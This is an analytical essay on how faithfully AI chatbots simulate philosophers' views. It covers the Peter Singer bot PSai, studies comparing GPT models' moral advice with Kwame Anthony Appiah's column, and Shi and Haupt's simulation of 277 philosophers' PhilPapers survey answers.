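Authors are close to the final authority on their own present opinions. People do answer carelessly, as Dennett did when he left out a sentence he later wished he had included. But Dennett supplied the correction himself, without a reader having to overrule him.

The published work is different because anyone can read it. An author remembers what he meant and knows the work well, so his reading of it is good evidence of what it means. But his arguments can have implications he never noticed. If a book argues that equal suffering deserves equal concern, and scientists then discover that some despised creature suffers, the book implies concern for that creature whether or not its author agrees. Singer implicitly accepts this in his reply, since he can call his past writings mistaken only if his present opinion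 doesn't determine what they mean.

His claim about transparency also depends on the target. Users can see that Singer has changed his mind only if the bot keeps giving the older answer. PSai's makers have instead moved it toward his current views, with Singer reviewing its answers and Ghose adjusting it. If they corrected every answer Singer disagreed with, users would see only his latest view.

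Reflective opinion leaves the most room to overrule a philosopher, since by definition it may differ from what he thinks now. If Hegel's salary did distort his conclusions, his followers may have understood his ideas better than he did. But they reinterpreted him in different ways, and each could claim to give the view Hegel should have reached. A bot that claims to know a philosopher's reflective opinion risks presenting its designer's conclusions, or the underlying model's, under the philosopher's name. If the philosopher is alive, we can partly check the bot's claim by putting the argument to him and seeing whether he changes his mind. Singer read Häyry's case for precaution and did not change his. One email is hardly full reflection, but it counts against the idea that more thought would lead him to agree with the bot.

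An author also has authority over whether a bot may use his name. Ghose pointed out that Singer's agreement to release PSai makes it authorized, but he treated its authenticity as a separate question. Singer could give or withdraw his permission regardless of how accurate the bot is.

Most of the philosophers people might want to consult are dead. Gibson (2025), in *PSai*, observes that Singer can say whether the bot is wrong, or right about his work but out of date, whereas the makers of an Aristotle bot would have only the texts and the opinions of people who know them. They could still try to represent his published work and test the bot against it, but they could not check a claim about what Aristotle would think today.

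### Other conversations with the bot

The public evidence about PSai consists of single conversations, which do not measure how faithfully it simulates Singer. Singer also read the bot's answers to Häyry before giving his own, which may have made him more inclined to agree with them.

A second comparison, on AI in schools, had a similar result. In the Inter-American Development Bank's *Exploring AI Ethics in Education* (2025), Singer generally agreed with the bot but rejected its advice that parents check whether a chatbot's values are "aligned with family teachings". He thinks teachers should sometimes challenge those teachings, as he does when he asks students from meat-eating families to consider factory farming. Almost any chatbot might have given much of the bot's other advice, such as encrypting student data and auditing for bias, so Singer's agreement with it shows little about how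 well the bot represents him.

The bank also interviewed Singer and found his answers strikingly similar to the bot's. But the two reasoned differently about replacing teachers with chatbots. The bot stressed the value of human contact and recommended chatbots only as a supplement. Singer shared the worry that poorer students would be left with machines, but he added that many of them already lack a good education, and that a chatbot's individual attention may be better than an overcrowded classroom without any. This comparison with the realistic alternative is typical of a utilitarian, and it is absent from the bot's published answers.

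The philosopher Nigel Warburton tried PSai for The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* and was impressed at first by its short, clear explanations of utilitarianism, but the novelty soon wore off. He found it more hectoring than Singer, whom he knows, because it kept steering him towards veganism and asked whether he had considered changing his diet. Häyry and Singer had found it too mild. Both impressions can be right, since a bot can keep returning to a topic without ever contradicting the user. Each of its first ten replies to Häyry ended with a question, but most of these questions invited his thoughts instead of exposing a difficulty in his position, as a Socratic questioner's would have.

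The chatbot's changes of voice also confused Warburton. Asked about eating animals, it answered as Singer, with "I argue". Asked whether it had ever eaten meat, it replied that Singer, "the philosopher on whom I am based", had done so earlier in his life. Referring to Singer in the third person is more honest about what the user is talking to, and it gives the user a claim about Singer to look up. When the chatbot answers as Singer, it attributes sentences to him that may come from his books or from the underlying model, and the user can't tell which. Sources would help with either form. APA's *LuFlot* (2024) describes a chatbot built on the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi that gives citations within its answers, so that readers can compare the answers with what Floridi wrote.

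## Model advice rated above a newspaper ethicist's

Singer could say where his chatbot went wrong because he compared its answers with his own views. In most experiments on moral advice from language models, researchers instead ask people whether the advice is good. The best-known of these compares model advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' letters in The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. People who didn't know who wrote each answer have rated model advice about as highly as his, or higher. These ratings don't show that a model can stand in for Appiah or other moral advisers, because people judged how good the advice was, not how closely it matched the adviser's own views.

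### GPT-4o against Appiah

In the first of two studies in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. The raters considered the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgments more often, though the differences were small.

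In the second study, 900 Americans rated advice by Appiah and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but saw no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

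Dillion and colleagues describe this as passing a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges must find a machine's moral answers at least as good as a person's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the test with weaker human opponents. The researchers showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was one of the best answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course.

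Nearly all the raters assumed that people had written all the passages. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, virtue and trustworthiness, and showed no significant preference on compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of them identified the computer's passage more than half the time. Most said that the passages differed in word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

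Raters in both of Dillion and colleagues' studies also often recognised the model's text. That would have counted as a failure in the Dennett quiz, where the model's answers had to resemble Dennett's. A model can pass a comparative test if people like its answers, even if they don't resemble anyone's.

### The Wharton experiments

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), of the Wharton business school, came closer to simulating Appiah. They took 20 letters that he had answered between May and August 2023 and gave them to a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have seen his answers. They told the model that it was an ethicist with "a very specific writing style" and asked for three or four long paragraphs in the first person. They also gave it one sample of Appiah's writing, a reply about parents who planned to disinherit children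 for marrying outside Judaism.

Terwiesch and Meincke revised the prompt many times, but only to match the length and layout of Appiah's replies. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words, and his averaged 343. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", but the prompt did not name Appiah or ask for the conclusions he would reach. The model may still have absorbed some of his opinions from earlier columns in its training data.

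In one letter, a man said he had hidden his trust fund, which paid him $25,000 a month, from his spouse of ten years, a hard-working doctor. GPT-4 replied that the secret breached the trust a marriage depends on and had kept the doctor from making an informed choice about working such long hours. It expressed sympathy for his wish to be loved for himself and encouraged him to confess. Many sensible people would give similar advice, so a rater could find the reply useful regardless of what Appiah had written.

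The raters were 100 people recruited online, a class of MBA students, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies to a letter and chose the more useful one.

| Raters | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Choices won by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
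| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The average ratings are almost identical. Only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference for GPT-4 when they had to choose. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports these results as the pilot for a larger study and reanalyses them. Just 11 experts chose between replies, and the 95% confidence interval for how often a typical expert would choose GPT-4's advice runs from 34% to 75%. The pilot could therefore have missed a clear preference among experts for either adviser.

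For the main study, Meincke and colleagues recruited 642 people online and showed each five of the 20 letters. One group saw only the letters and said they would rather have advice from an AI such as ChatGPT than from a human expert 27.4% of the time. A second group read both replies, labeled by author, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the replies without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

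The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% may mean that people distrust AI less once they see what it can do. It may also reflect a change in the question, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, from whose advice people wanted to which text was more useful. Someone can admire a machine's answer and still want to hear from a person. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the difference of about seven percentage points between them is better evidence that labels matter. *A moral Turing test* reports a similar effect with GPT-3.5, an older model. People agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

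With the labels hidden, GPT-4's lead was smaller than in the pilot, and usefulness ratings for the two advisers did not differ significantly. Dillion and colleagues may have found a larger lead for several reasons, including their use of a newer model. Meincke and colleagues add that GPT-4o's training data may have covered the period when some of the columns appeared.

The Wharton researchers also found four letters for which the AI did worse once people had read its advice. The letters were about beachgoers who claim a spot and then leave, a reward for a stolen bicycle, the entrance fee at a Confederate historical site, and a department chair's use of ChatGPT for paperwork. They were less emotional than most of the letters, and Appiah had told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. On these letters, at least, the advice differed in substance as well as in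 wording.

### New scenarios and professional philosophers

People who write to an advice columnist have already picked out the facts that seem to matter, which makes part of the moral reasoning easy. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) used scenarios in which nobody had done this. They compared six models with laypeople and, in a second experiment, with professional philosophers. For each scenario, the models and people listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what further information would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

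The first experiment used 12 short scenarios from earlier research. No model did significantly worse than laypeople on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.33, which means raters would prefer its list of features to the layperson's about 58% of the time. The lay answers were better than typical, because Kilov and colleagues had selected the best of four to six for each scenario.

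The second experiment used 12 new scenarios written from unpublished everyday stories, with morally loaded words removed and the important facts left among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Claude's coefficient was −0.35, so raters would prefer its list only about 41% of the time. GPT-4o lost its lead but did not fall significantly behind. Models and laypeople did about equally well at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, so the models' weakness was mainly in noticing and weighing the relevant facts.

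The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any task. Kilov and colleagues think this suggests that laypeople can reason about such cases at a comparable level. It could also mean that the raters, who were laypeople, could not recognize what philosophical training had added. If so, a tie between GPT-4 and Appiah among similar raters is weak evidence that GPT-4 has his skill. These explanations cannot be distinguished because the experiment measured quality only by the raters' opinions.

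Newer models have probably overcome some of the weakness. Although he co-wrote the six-model study, Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Better moral reasoning would not necessarily make them better simulations, since a faithful simulation of Appiah would also miss whatever he missed.

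### Preferred advice and faithful advice

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that he used to enjoy The Ethicist but stopped reading it after the 2023 experiment. Knowing that he "might as well ask ChatGPT" had taken the fun out of it. He also suggested asking a model how a liberal or a conservative would handle a dilemma, or what the pope would say. The ratings partly support treating the model as an equally good adviser, but they provide no evidence that it is a reliable source of other people's views.

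If a model simulated Appiah perfectly, its replies would match his in content and style, so raters would have no reason to prefer either and each would win about half the time. A model that wins 60% of the choices must therefore differ from him in some way that raters notice and like. The difference could be in tone alone or in the advice.

A model could win more choices by departing from Appiah's views. Suppose that Appiah answers ten letters, giving the popular verdict on seven and an unpopular one on three, and that a model gives the popular verdict on all ten. Raters choose each half the time when the two agree, and 80% choose the popular verdict when they disagree. The model then wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59 of the choices, which is close to the actual model's result with Wharton's online participants. Yet it is wrong about Appiah on three letters in ten, and these are the letters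 on which a reader would learn most from consulting him. If its developers corrected those three answers, the model would be more faithful to Appiah, but its share would fall to 50%.

Two advisers who disagree about everything can be equally popular, so a tie doesn't show that the model simulates Appiah faithfully either. The preference results are consistent with a model that matches nearly all of his verdicts or one that misses many of them.

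The models' appeal may come partly from giving popular advice. Appiah exchanged emails with the Wharton researchers after the study and, as Terwiesch recalls, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Models are well placed to find one, since by 2023 researchers had reported a correlation of 0.95 between a model's moral ratings and laypeople's. Terwiesch and Meincke add that post-training probably discourages controversial statements.

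They also point out that average ratings penalise advice that divides people. An adviser who always scores 5 out of 7 beats one who scores 1 from half the raters and 7 from the other half, for an average of 4. But someone who consults several advisers may get more from a 1 and a 7 than from two 5s, because she can ignore the unhelpful advice. A panel of simulated advisers who each give the reply most people would approve of would do well in a ratings study but offer its user very little choice.

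### Whether crowds can judge an ethicist

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the ratings, telling Scientific American that someone who reads a letter and its answers quickly might have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long and earnest thought. He thought it wrong to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's.

The best evidence against this objection comes from the Wharton panel, whose academics and clergy think about ethics professionally and did not clearly prefer Appiah's advice either. Panelists who had to choose between replies took a median of 39 minutes over about ten letters and a short survey. Even the online participants took 29 minutes over the same task, or nearly three minutes a letter, which is enough time for more than a glance. But the panel was too small to rule out a substantial preference for Appiah.

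Terwiesch and Meincke also defend ratings in principle. They argue that most ethical dilemmas have no single best answer, so the fairest measure of advice is how useful it seems to the person who needs it. This has some force, because advice that doesn't move its reader has partly failed, however much thought went into it. But the raters only imagined being in the letter writers' position and would not have to live with the results. *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, a psychologist's opinion piece in Scientific American, adds that people don't always recognise good advice when they see it. It also describes a series of experiments in which people learning a word-search game did no better with advice from its top scorers than with advice from low scorers, which is a reason not to defer to experts automatically.

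Marcus and the Wharton researchers disagree about who can judge the quality of advice. Neither view settles whether GPT-4 gave the advice Appiah would have given. Readers can see that a model's reply to a letter contradicts Appiah's even if they dislike his, but they may overlook the contradiction if they like both.

### Comparing the answers with Appiah's

None of these researchers appears to have scored how often a model reached Appiah's verdict or gave his reasons. They could have, because he had published a reply to every letter they used. Meincke and colleagues come closest, with their remark about the four letters he answered more directly.

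Daniel Sokol, a barrister and medical ethicist, has an honesty test for clinicians, marked out of 44. He describes giving it to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3 model, in *Meet your new medical ethicist* (BMJ, 2025), and reports a score of 43 in *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026). A test like this checks verdicts directly, but 139 medical students had averaged 39.8, so most of its questions are easy, which makes it a weak test of fidelity.

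*Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers with experts' written opinions on 51 cases in research ethics. The models' average scores on a combination of four measures of textual similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. They scored lowest, at 0.25 to 0.30, on the part of the answer that proposed what to do. But similar wording is a poor guide to agreement. "You should tell your wife" and "You should not tell your wife" share nearly all their words, and two writers can give the same advice in different language.

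The most useful template for a new test is *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), which scores verdicts and reasons separately. Human annotators and language models judged the same 500 short moral cases. For some types of case, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list that included harm, promise-keeping, justice and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89% of cases.

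The reasons matched less well. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two respondents shared by the number that either had selected. If one cites harm and respect and the other cites harm and justice, they share one of three reasons, for an overlap of 0.33. On everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two humans, 0.35 between a human and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, and the human–model figure includes weaker open models. But the leading models agreed with one another about reasons far more than people did. The reasons a model selects also may not be what produced its verdict.

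A test of fidelity to Appiah could use the same approach:

1. Researchers would collect letters that he answered after the model's training data ended, and would block its access to the internet.
2. They would have the model answer each letter several times under different instructions: with no persona, as an unnamed ethicist, as Appiah by name, as Appiah with relevant passages from his books and columns, and as a different philosopher. A second human ethicist would answer the same letters.
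3. An editor would rewrite all the replies in one neutral style, and readers who didn't know their source would record each verdict, the reasons for it and which reason carried most weight. "Tell her, but only after the wedding" would count as a different verdict from "Tell her".
4. The researchers would report agreement with Appiah for every condition, and separately for the letters on which he disagreed with the model's answer without a persona. A gain on those letters would show that the model had learned something about him in particular.
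5. Appiah would answer some of the letters again months later without rereading his replies, to show how consistent he is. He would also respond to a few objections, and so would the model.

The second human ethicist serves as a baseline, because thoughtful people often agree. If that ethicist, judging independently, matches Appiah on 15 of 20 letters and the model answering as Appiah also matches him on 15, the model's score is not evidence that it captures his particular views.

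The researchers could then ask new raters which of the original replies they preferred, and compare the results for letters where the model reached Appiah's verdict with the results for letters where it didn't. If raters preferred the model's replies more often when it disagreed with him, its popularity would come partly from failing to simulate him. If they preferred its replies equally often in both cases, its advantage would more likely come from how it writes.

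## Simulating 277 professional philosophers one by one

Many academic philosophers have published their positions on a standard list of questions. Shi and Haupt had language models answer 100 of these questions as each of 277 philosophers, then compared the results with the philosophers' own answers. The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another much less than the real ones did. Some of that difference would appear even if a model knew the profession well, because giving the single best guess for each person usually understates how much people disagree.

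### Profiles and questions

The questions come from a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. They cover all of philosophy, including whether God exists, whether capital punishment is permissible and whether people may eat animals. The 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey were anonymous by default, so Shi and Haupt collected the answers that some philosophers display on their public profiles at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

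Each persona listed where the philosopher worked, where and when they earned their doctorate, up to five areas of specialization and up to eight other interests, but none of their philosophical positions. The prompt then gave a question with its possible answers and asked the model to take a stance based on the profile. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it was a specialist in ancient philosophy with an interest in ethics, then ask whether abortion is permissible.

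Shi and Haupt tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B). They also tested a version of Llama that they had trained further on survey answers. They set the temperature to 0 so that each model gave its most probable answer. They scored rejecting a view as 0, leaning against it as 0.25, being agnostic as 0.5, leaning toward it as 0.75 and accepting it as 1.

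| Source of the answers | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view | Error in applied ethics | Error in philosophy of religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
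| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

### Less disagreement

The real philosophers' average variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, or one step on the five-step scale. GPT-5.1's average variance of 0.026 corresponds to about two-thirds of a step. Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten questions, including one on how much philosophical knowledge there is. The real philosophers agreed most about which beings have minds (variance 0.002) and disagreed most about arguments for God's existence (0.17).

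The figures depend on how one scores questions with several options. Shi and Haupt use the option that drew the most responses on their project page, but the one with the highest variance in their paper. On the page, the variance is 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models. With either method, every model's variance is well below the philosophers', and in the paper GPT-5.1 does no better than the older GPT-4o.

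### Stronger links between specialism and view

Shi and Haupt also measured how strongly philosophers' views correlate with their backgrounds, mainly their specialisms. The correlations run from 0, where a specialism doesn't help predict a view, to 1, where it predicts the view exactly. The strongest correlation in the models' answers was 0.93. Shi and Haupt compare this with a maximum of 0.29 in the full survey, which was between specialising in metaphysics and holding that there are substantial, objective facts about what exists.

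That comparison overstates the difference, because the survey's published results include stronger correlations. Specialising in philosophy of religion correlates at 0.40 with belief in God, and at 0.48 with the view that design explains why the universe's physical constants suit life. The models' strongest correlations are still far higher.

The average absolute correlation between traits and views was 0.099 among the 277 philosophers and 0.077 to 0.091 in the models. The philosophers' figure is about what chance would produce, because each question has only about 53 human answers, and unrelated traits and views would have an average absolute correlation of roughly 0.11 in samples that small. The argument that the models exaggerate stereotypes therefore depends on particular strong correlations, which Shi and Haupt sort into matching, amplified and spurious effects.

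GPT-5.1 correctly simulated philosophers of religion as more likely to favour theism, but it exaggerated the link. In the full survey, 77.8% of philosophers of religion favoured theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. Among the simulated philosophers, the correlation between specialising in philosophy of religion and favouring theism was 0.88, more than twice the correlation among the real ones.

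An amplified effect is a real difference that the simulations exaggerate. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than other respondents to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, the reasoning by which people decide how to act. In the simulations they were 68.9 points more likely on average, and the effect was statistically significant in all seven models.

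A spurious effect is one that appears in the simulations but not among real philosophers. Shi and Haupt's main example concerns personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as it does. On the rival psychological view, a person lasts as long as their memories and character continue. In the full survey, philosophers of biology did not differ significantly from their colleagues about the biological view. Yet four of the seven models simulated them as about 43 points more likely to hold it, and this link produced GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.93.

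Shi and Haupt suspect that the models are associating words, in this case "biology" and "biological". Logic and logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, may be another such pair. In the answers simulated by GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude, specialising in logic was the best predictor of views on logicism, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.89, but this link is not on the survey's list of strongest correlations.

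The same tendency could mislead someone who wants moral advice. In Mistral's simulations, specialising in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong, correlated with answers about consequentialism at 0.76 in absolute value. No such link appears among the survey's strongest correlations either. Real specialists in normative ethics disagree about consequentialism, so their specialism is a poor guide to which side they take.

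### Errors by field

Shi and Haupt compared the models' accuracy across subjects using the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between simulated and real answers that gives large misses extra weight. Averaged over the models, the error was lowest in philosophy of science, at 0.193, and highest in philosophy of religion, at 0.368. Ethics and moral philosophy was in the middle, at 0.234, and applied ethics was among the worst, at 0.265. The individual questions with the largest errors included whether one would choose immortality (0.485), whether capitalism or socialism is better (0.444) and whether capital punishment is permissible (0.402).

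Shi and Haupt explain the pattern by saying that the models do well where the profession has a consensus and badly where answers depend on personal conviction. A simpler explanation is that any method also makes larger errors on questions that divide people more. If a program knew nothing about individuals and gave everyone the average human answer, its error on each question would equal the standard deviation of the human answers. On arguments for God's existence, where the human variance is 0.17, its error would be about 0.41, compared with 0.452 for the models.

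Over all 100 questions, the models' errors by field average about 0.24. The program's errors would average no more than 0.25, the square root of 0.062. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the program needs the average human answer in advance. Even so, information about each philosopher's specialisms, interests and education does not seem to have helped the models much in predicting individual views.

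The averages also hide large differences between models. In philosophy of religion, Claude's error was 0.19, while Llama's was 0.69. Llama therefore did worse than a program that answered "agnostic" to every question, whose error could not exceed 0.5. In applied ethics, individual models' errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, and most were well above the 0.265 that Shi and Haupt report for the field as a whole.

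### How one view goes with another

A philosopher who thinks the mind is physical is also likely to be an atheist. To see whether the simulations preserve such connections, Shi and Haupt correlated the real philosophers' answers to every pair of questions, did the same for the simulated ones, and compared the two sets of correlations. The correlation between the two sets was weak, at 0.156 for Claude, the best model, and 0.041 for the two worst.

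They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which people's answers differ, much as a left–right scale summarises many political opinions. Six dimensions accounted for 22.4% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28 to 34% among the simulated ones, so six dimensions summarised the simulated views better. The dimensions also differed in content. The largest one for the real philosophers combined questions about true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds and uploading minds to computers, while GPT-4o's was mostly about consciousness and the mind.

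These results are hard to interpret, because the 277 philosophers' answers don't closely resemble those in the full survey either. In the survey organisers' analysis, the two largest dimensions accounted for 12.3% and 8.8% of the variation, and each of the next four for at least 2%. Together, these six accounted for at least 29%, which is within the models' range. The largest dimension concerned realism, especially about morality, and had little to do with true contradictions. The organisers filled in missing answers with estimates, which Shi and Haupt avoided because it can inflate correlations, so the two analyses are not strictly comparable. Even so, the claim that models reduce philosophical disagreement to too few dimensions is less secure than the finding about variance.

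### The trade-off in further training

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. They took 3,434 answers by 226 philosophers from the earlier PhilPapers survey of 2009 and paired each real stance with its opposite. If a philosopher had accepted a view, the training favored accepting it over rejecting it.

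The training brought the simulated mix of strong and weak correlations between questions much closer to the human mix, reducing a measure of the distance between them by 60%, from 0.155 to 0.062. The model got only slightly better at reproducing which questions were strongly correlated, with its score rising from 0.064 to 0.083. Its errors in applied ethics and philosophy of religion fell by more than half.

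But the simulated philosophers also became more alike. Their variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer. Shi and Haupt also report that average entropy fell from 0.662 to 0.605. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and one when people divide evenly between two answers. Answers about abortion became less diverse, but those about environmental ethics became more diverse.

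Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted its training data, that it had too few examples, or that this kind of training favours a single "correct" position. The lack of explicit demographic information in the 2009 results may also have contributed. If 70% of the examples favour a view and nothing in them distinguishes the philosophers who hold it from those who don't, training makes that view the more likely answer for everyone. At temperature 0, the model then gives that answer every time.

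### What a well-informed guesser would do

The same reasoning applies to models without the extra training. A profile that lists someone's specialisms doesn't determine most of her opinions. A model that must give one answer, and always gives the most probable one, will therefore treat a view that people with that profile tend to hold as one they all hold.

Suppose that a tenth of philosophers specialise in religion, that 77.8% of these specialists are theists, and that 17% of other philosophers are. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each philosopher either accepts theism (1) or rejects it (0). The overall share of theists is 0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 0.23. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, here 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18. The correlation between specialising in religion and being a theist is then 0.43, close to the 0.40 in the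 actual survey.

Suppose a model has the correct percentages but no information about any individual philosopher except whether she specialises in religion. Its most accurate prediction is that every specialist is a theist and nobody else is. Theists then make up 10% of the simulated profession, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the correlation between specialising in religion and being a theist is 1. The simulation halves the disagreement among philosophers and more than doubles the correlation, even though the model's percentages are correct.

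It could avoid this by drawing answers at random in the right proportions, making 77.8% of the simulated specialists theists and 17% of the others. The profession would then look right as a whole, but the model would be wrong about more individuals:

| | Theists | Variance | Correlation | Individuals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 23% | 0.18 | 0.43 | – |
| Best guess for each person | 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 82% |
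| Random draw at the right rates | 23% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 71% |

With so little information, a simulation can't both predict individuals as well as possible and reproduce the group's disagreement. The best guess suits someone who wants to know what a particular philosopher thinks, while the random draw suits someone who wants a panel that disagrees as philosophers do. Another way to represent that disagreement is to ask the model what share of philosophers hold each view.

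When most people in every group lean the same way, which is common, best guesses give all the personas the same answer and the disagreement disappears. In other cases, best guesses can increase the variance. If 51% of specialists and 10% of an equally large group of other philosophers held some view, the guesses would split the profession in half, although only about 30% held it.

### What the best-guess argument explains

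We should expect a model that makes well-informed guesses about each philosopher to produce low variance, questions on which every persona agrees, and exaggerated versions of real differences. This is enough to explain GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 between specializing in philosophy of religion and accepting theism. It could also explain the amplified effect among specialists in ancient philosophy, since best guesses can turn a real difference of 26 points between groups into one of 100 points, or into none, depending on which view leads in each group.

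Changing the temperature, however, would not correct the spurious effects. In the full survey, 19.1% of philosophers favoured the biological view of personal identity and 43.7% the psychological view. Among the 277, philosophers of biology were 11.4 percentage points more likely than others to favour the biological view. Even if that difference were real, only about 30% of them would hold the biological view, and the psychological view would still be the better guess. A model that assigns them the biological view is therefore wrong about the profession.

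Some of the uniformity also arose because Mistral and Qwen tended to repeat one point on the answer scale rather than predict each philosopher's likeliest view. Mistral answered "agnostic" 53.9% of the time, and Qwen answered "lean toward" 54.5% of the time.

The cause of the mismatch in how views go together is harder to identify. A well-informed guesser would exaggerate real connections but would not invent connections between questions that merely share a topic. But the prompt posed a single question, so a model apparently could not use the answers it had already given for the same philosopher. A real atheist's atheism influences what she thinks about the mind, while a simulated atheist's answers could be connected only through her profile. Some connections would therefore have been lost however well the model understood philosophy.

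### Gaps in the human answers

The philosophers gave only 5,281 of the 27,700 answers in a full set, so 81% of the human data is missing. If the answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in any given pair. A correlation based on ten people is mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation would match it poorly. This is another reason to give little weight to the low scores for reproducing correlations between views.

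The missing answers may also affect the comparison of variances. Shi and Haupt assume that philosophers skip questions they haven't thought about deeply, and that skipping is unrelated to the position they would have taken. But people who haven't thought about a question may also be less likely to hold a firm view on it. If so, the published answers contain too many firm acceptances and rejections, and the profession's true variance is lower than 0.062. The models had to respond to every question, including those a philosopher would have skipped.

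The models' data are also incomplete, covering 30 to 64% of the possible answers. Shi and Haupt attribute the gaps to refusals and unreadable replies, but they also report that every reply from GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude was readable. When a model chose one of several options, the scoring may have left the others blank, whereas the original survey counted them as rejected. That would lower the measured variance on such questions for both people and models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

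The groups of specialists are smaller still. For the effects that Shi and Haupt suggest may be spurious, their sample contains fewer than five specialists, too few for the statistical test they used. They acknowledge this and rely on the full survey for support. The full survey supports their suggestion about philosophers of biology, but it shows that another effect on their list, the link between ancient philosophy and Aristotelian practical reason, is real. They describe that link elsewhere as amplified.

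Even the full survey includes few specialists in some fields. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, only 48 decision theorists answered the survey's one question about their best-known puzzle. In a group that small, a reported share of 73% could easily be off by ten points.

The 277 are not a random sample of the profession either. Nearly three-quarters are North American, compared with about half in the full survey, and all chose to put their opinions online. These biases matter less for comparing the models with the philosophers, since the models simulated the same 277 people.

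### Simulated physicists and philosophers of science

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera simulated 535 physicists and philosophers of science with GPT-3.5 and reached a more favourable conclusion. The physicists' personas are the better comparison with Shi and Haupt's, because they too left out philosophical opinions. They contained only a field of research, years of experience, and whether the work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. On 21 of the 30 statements, the simulated physicists' average rating was within ten points of the real physicists' average on a 100-point scale. The model could not have memorised the results, because OpenAI released it before the survey appeared.

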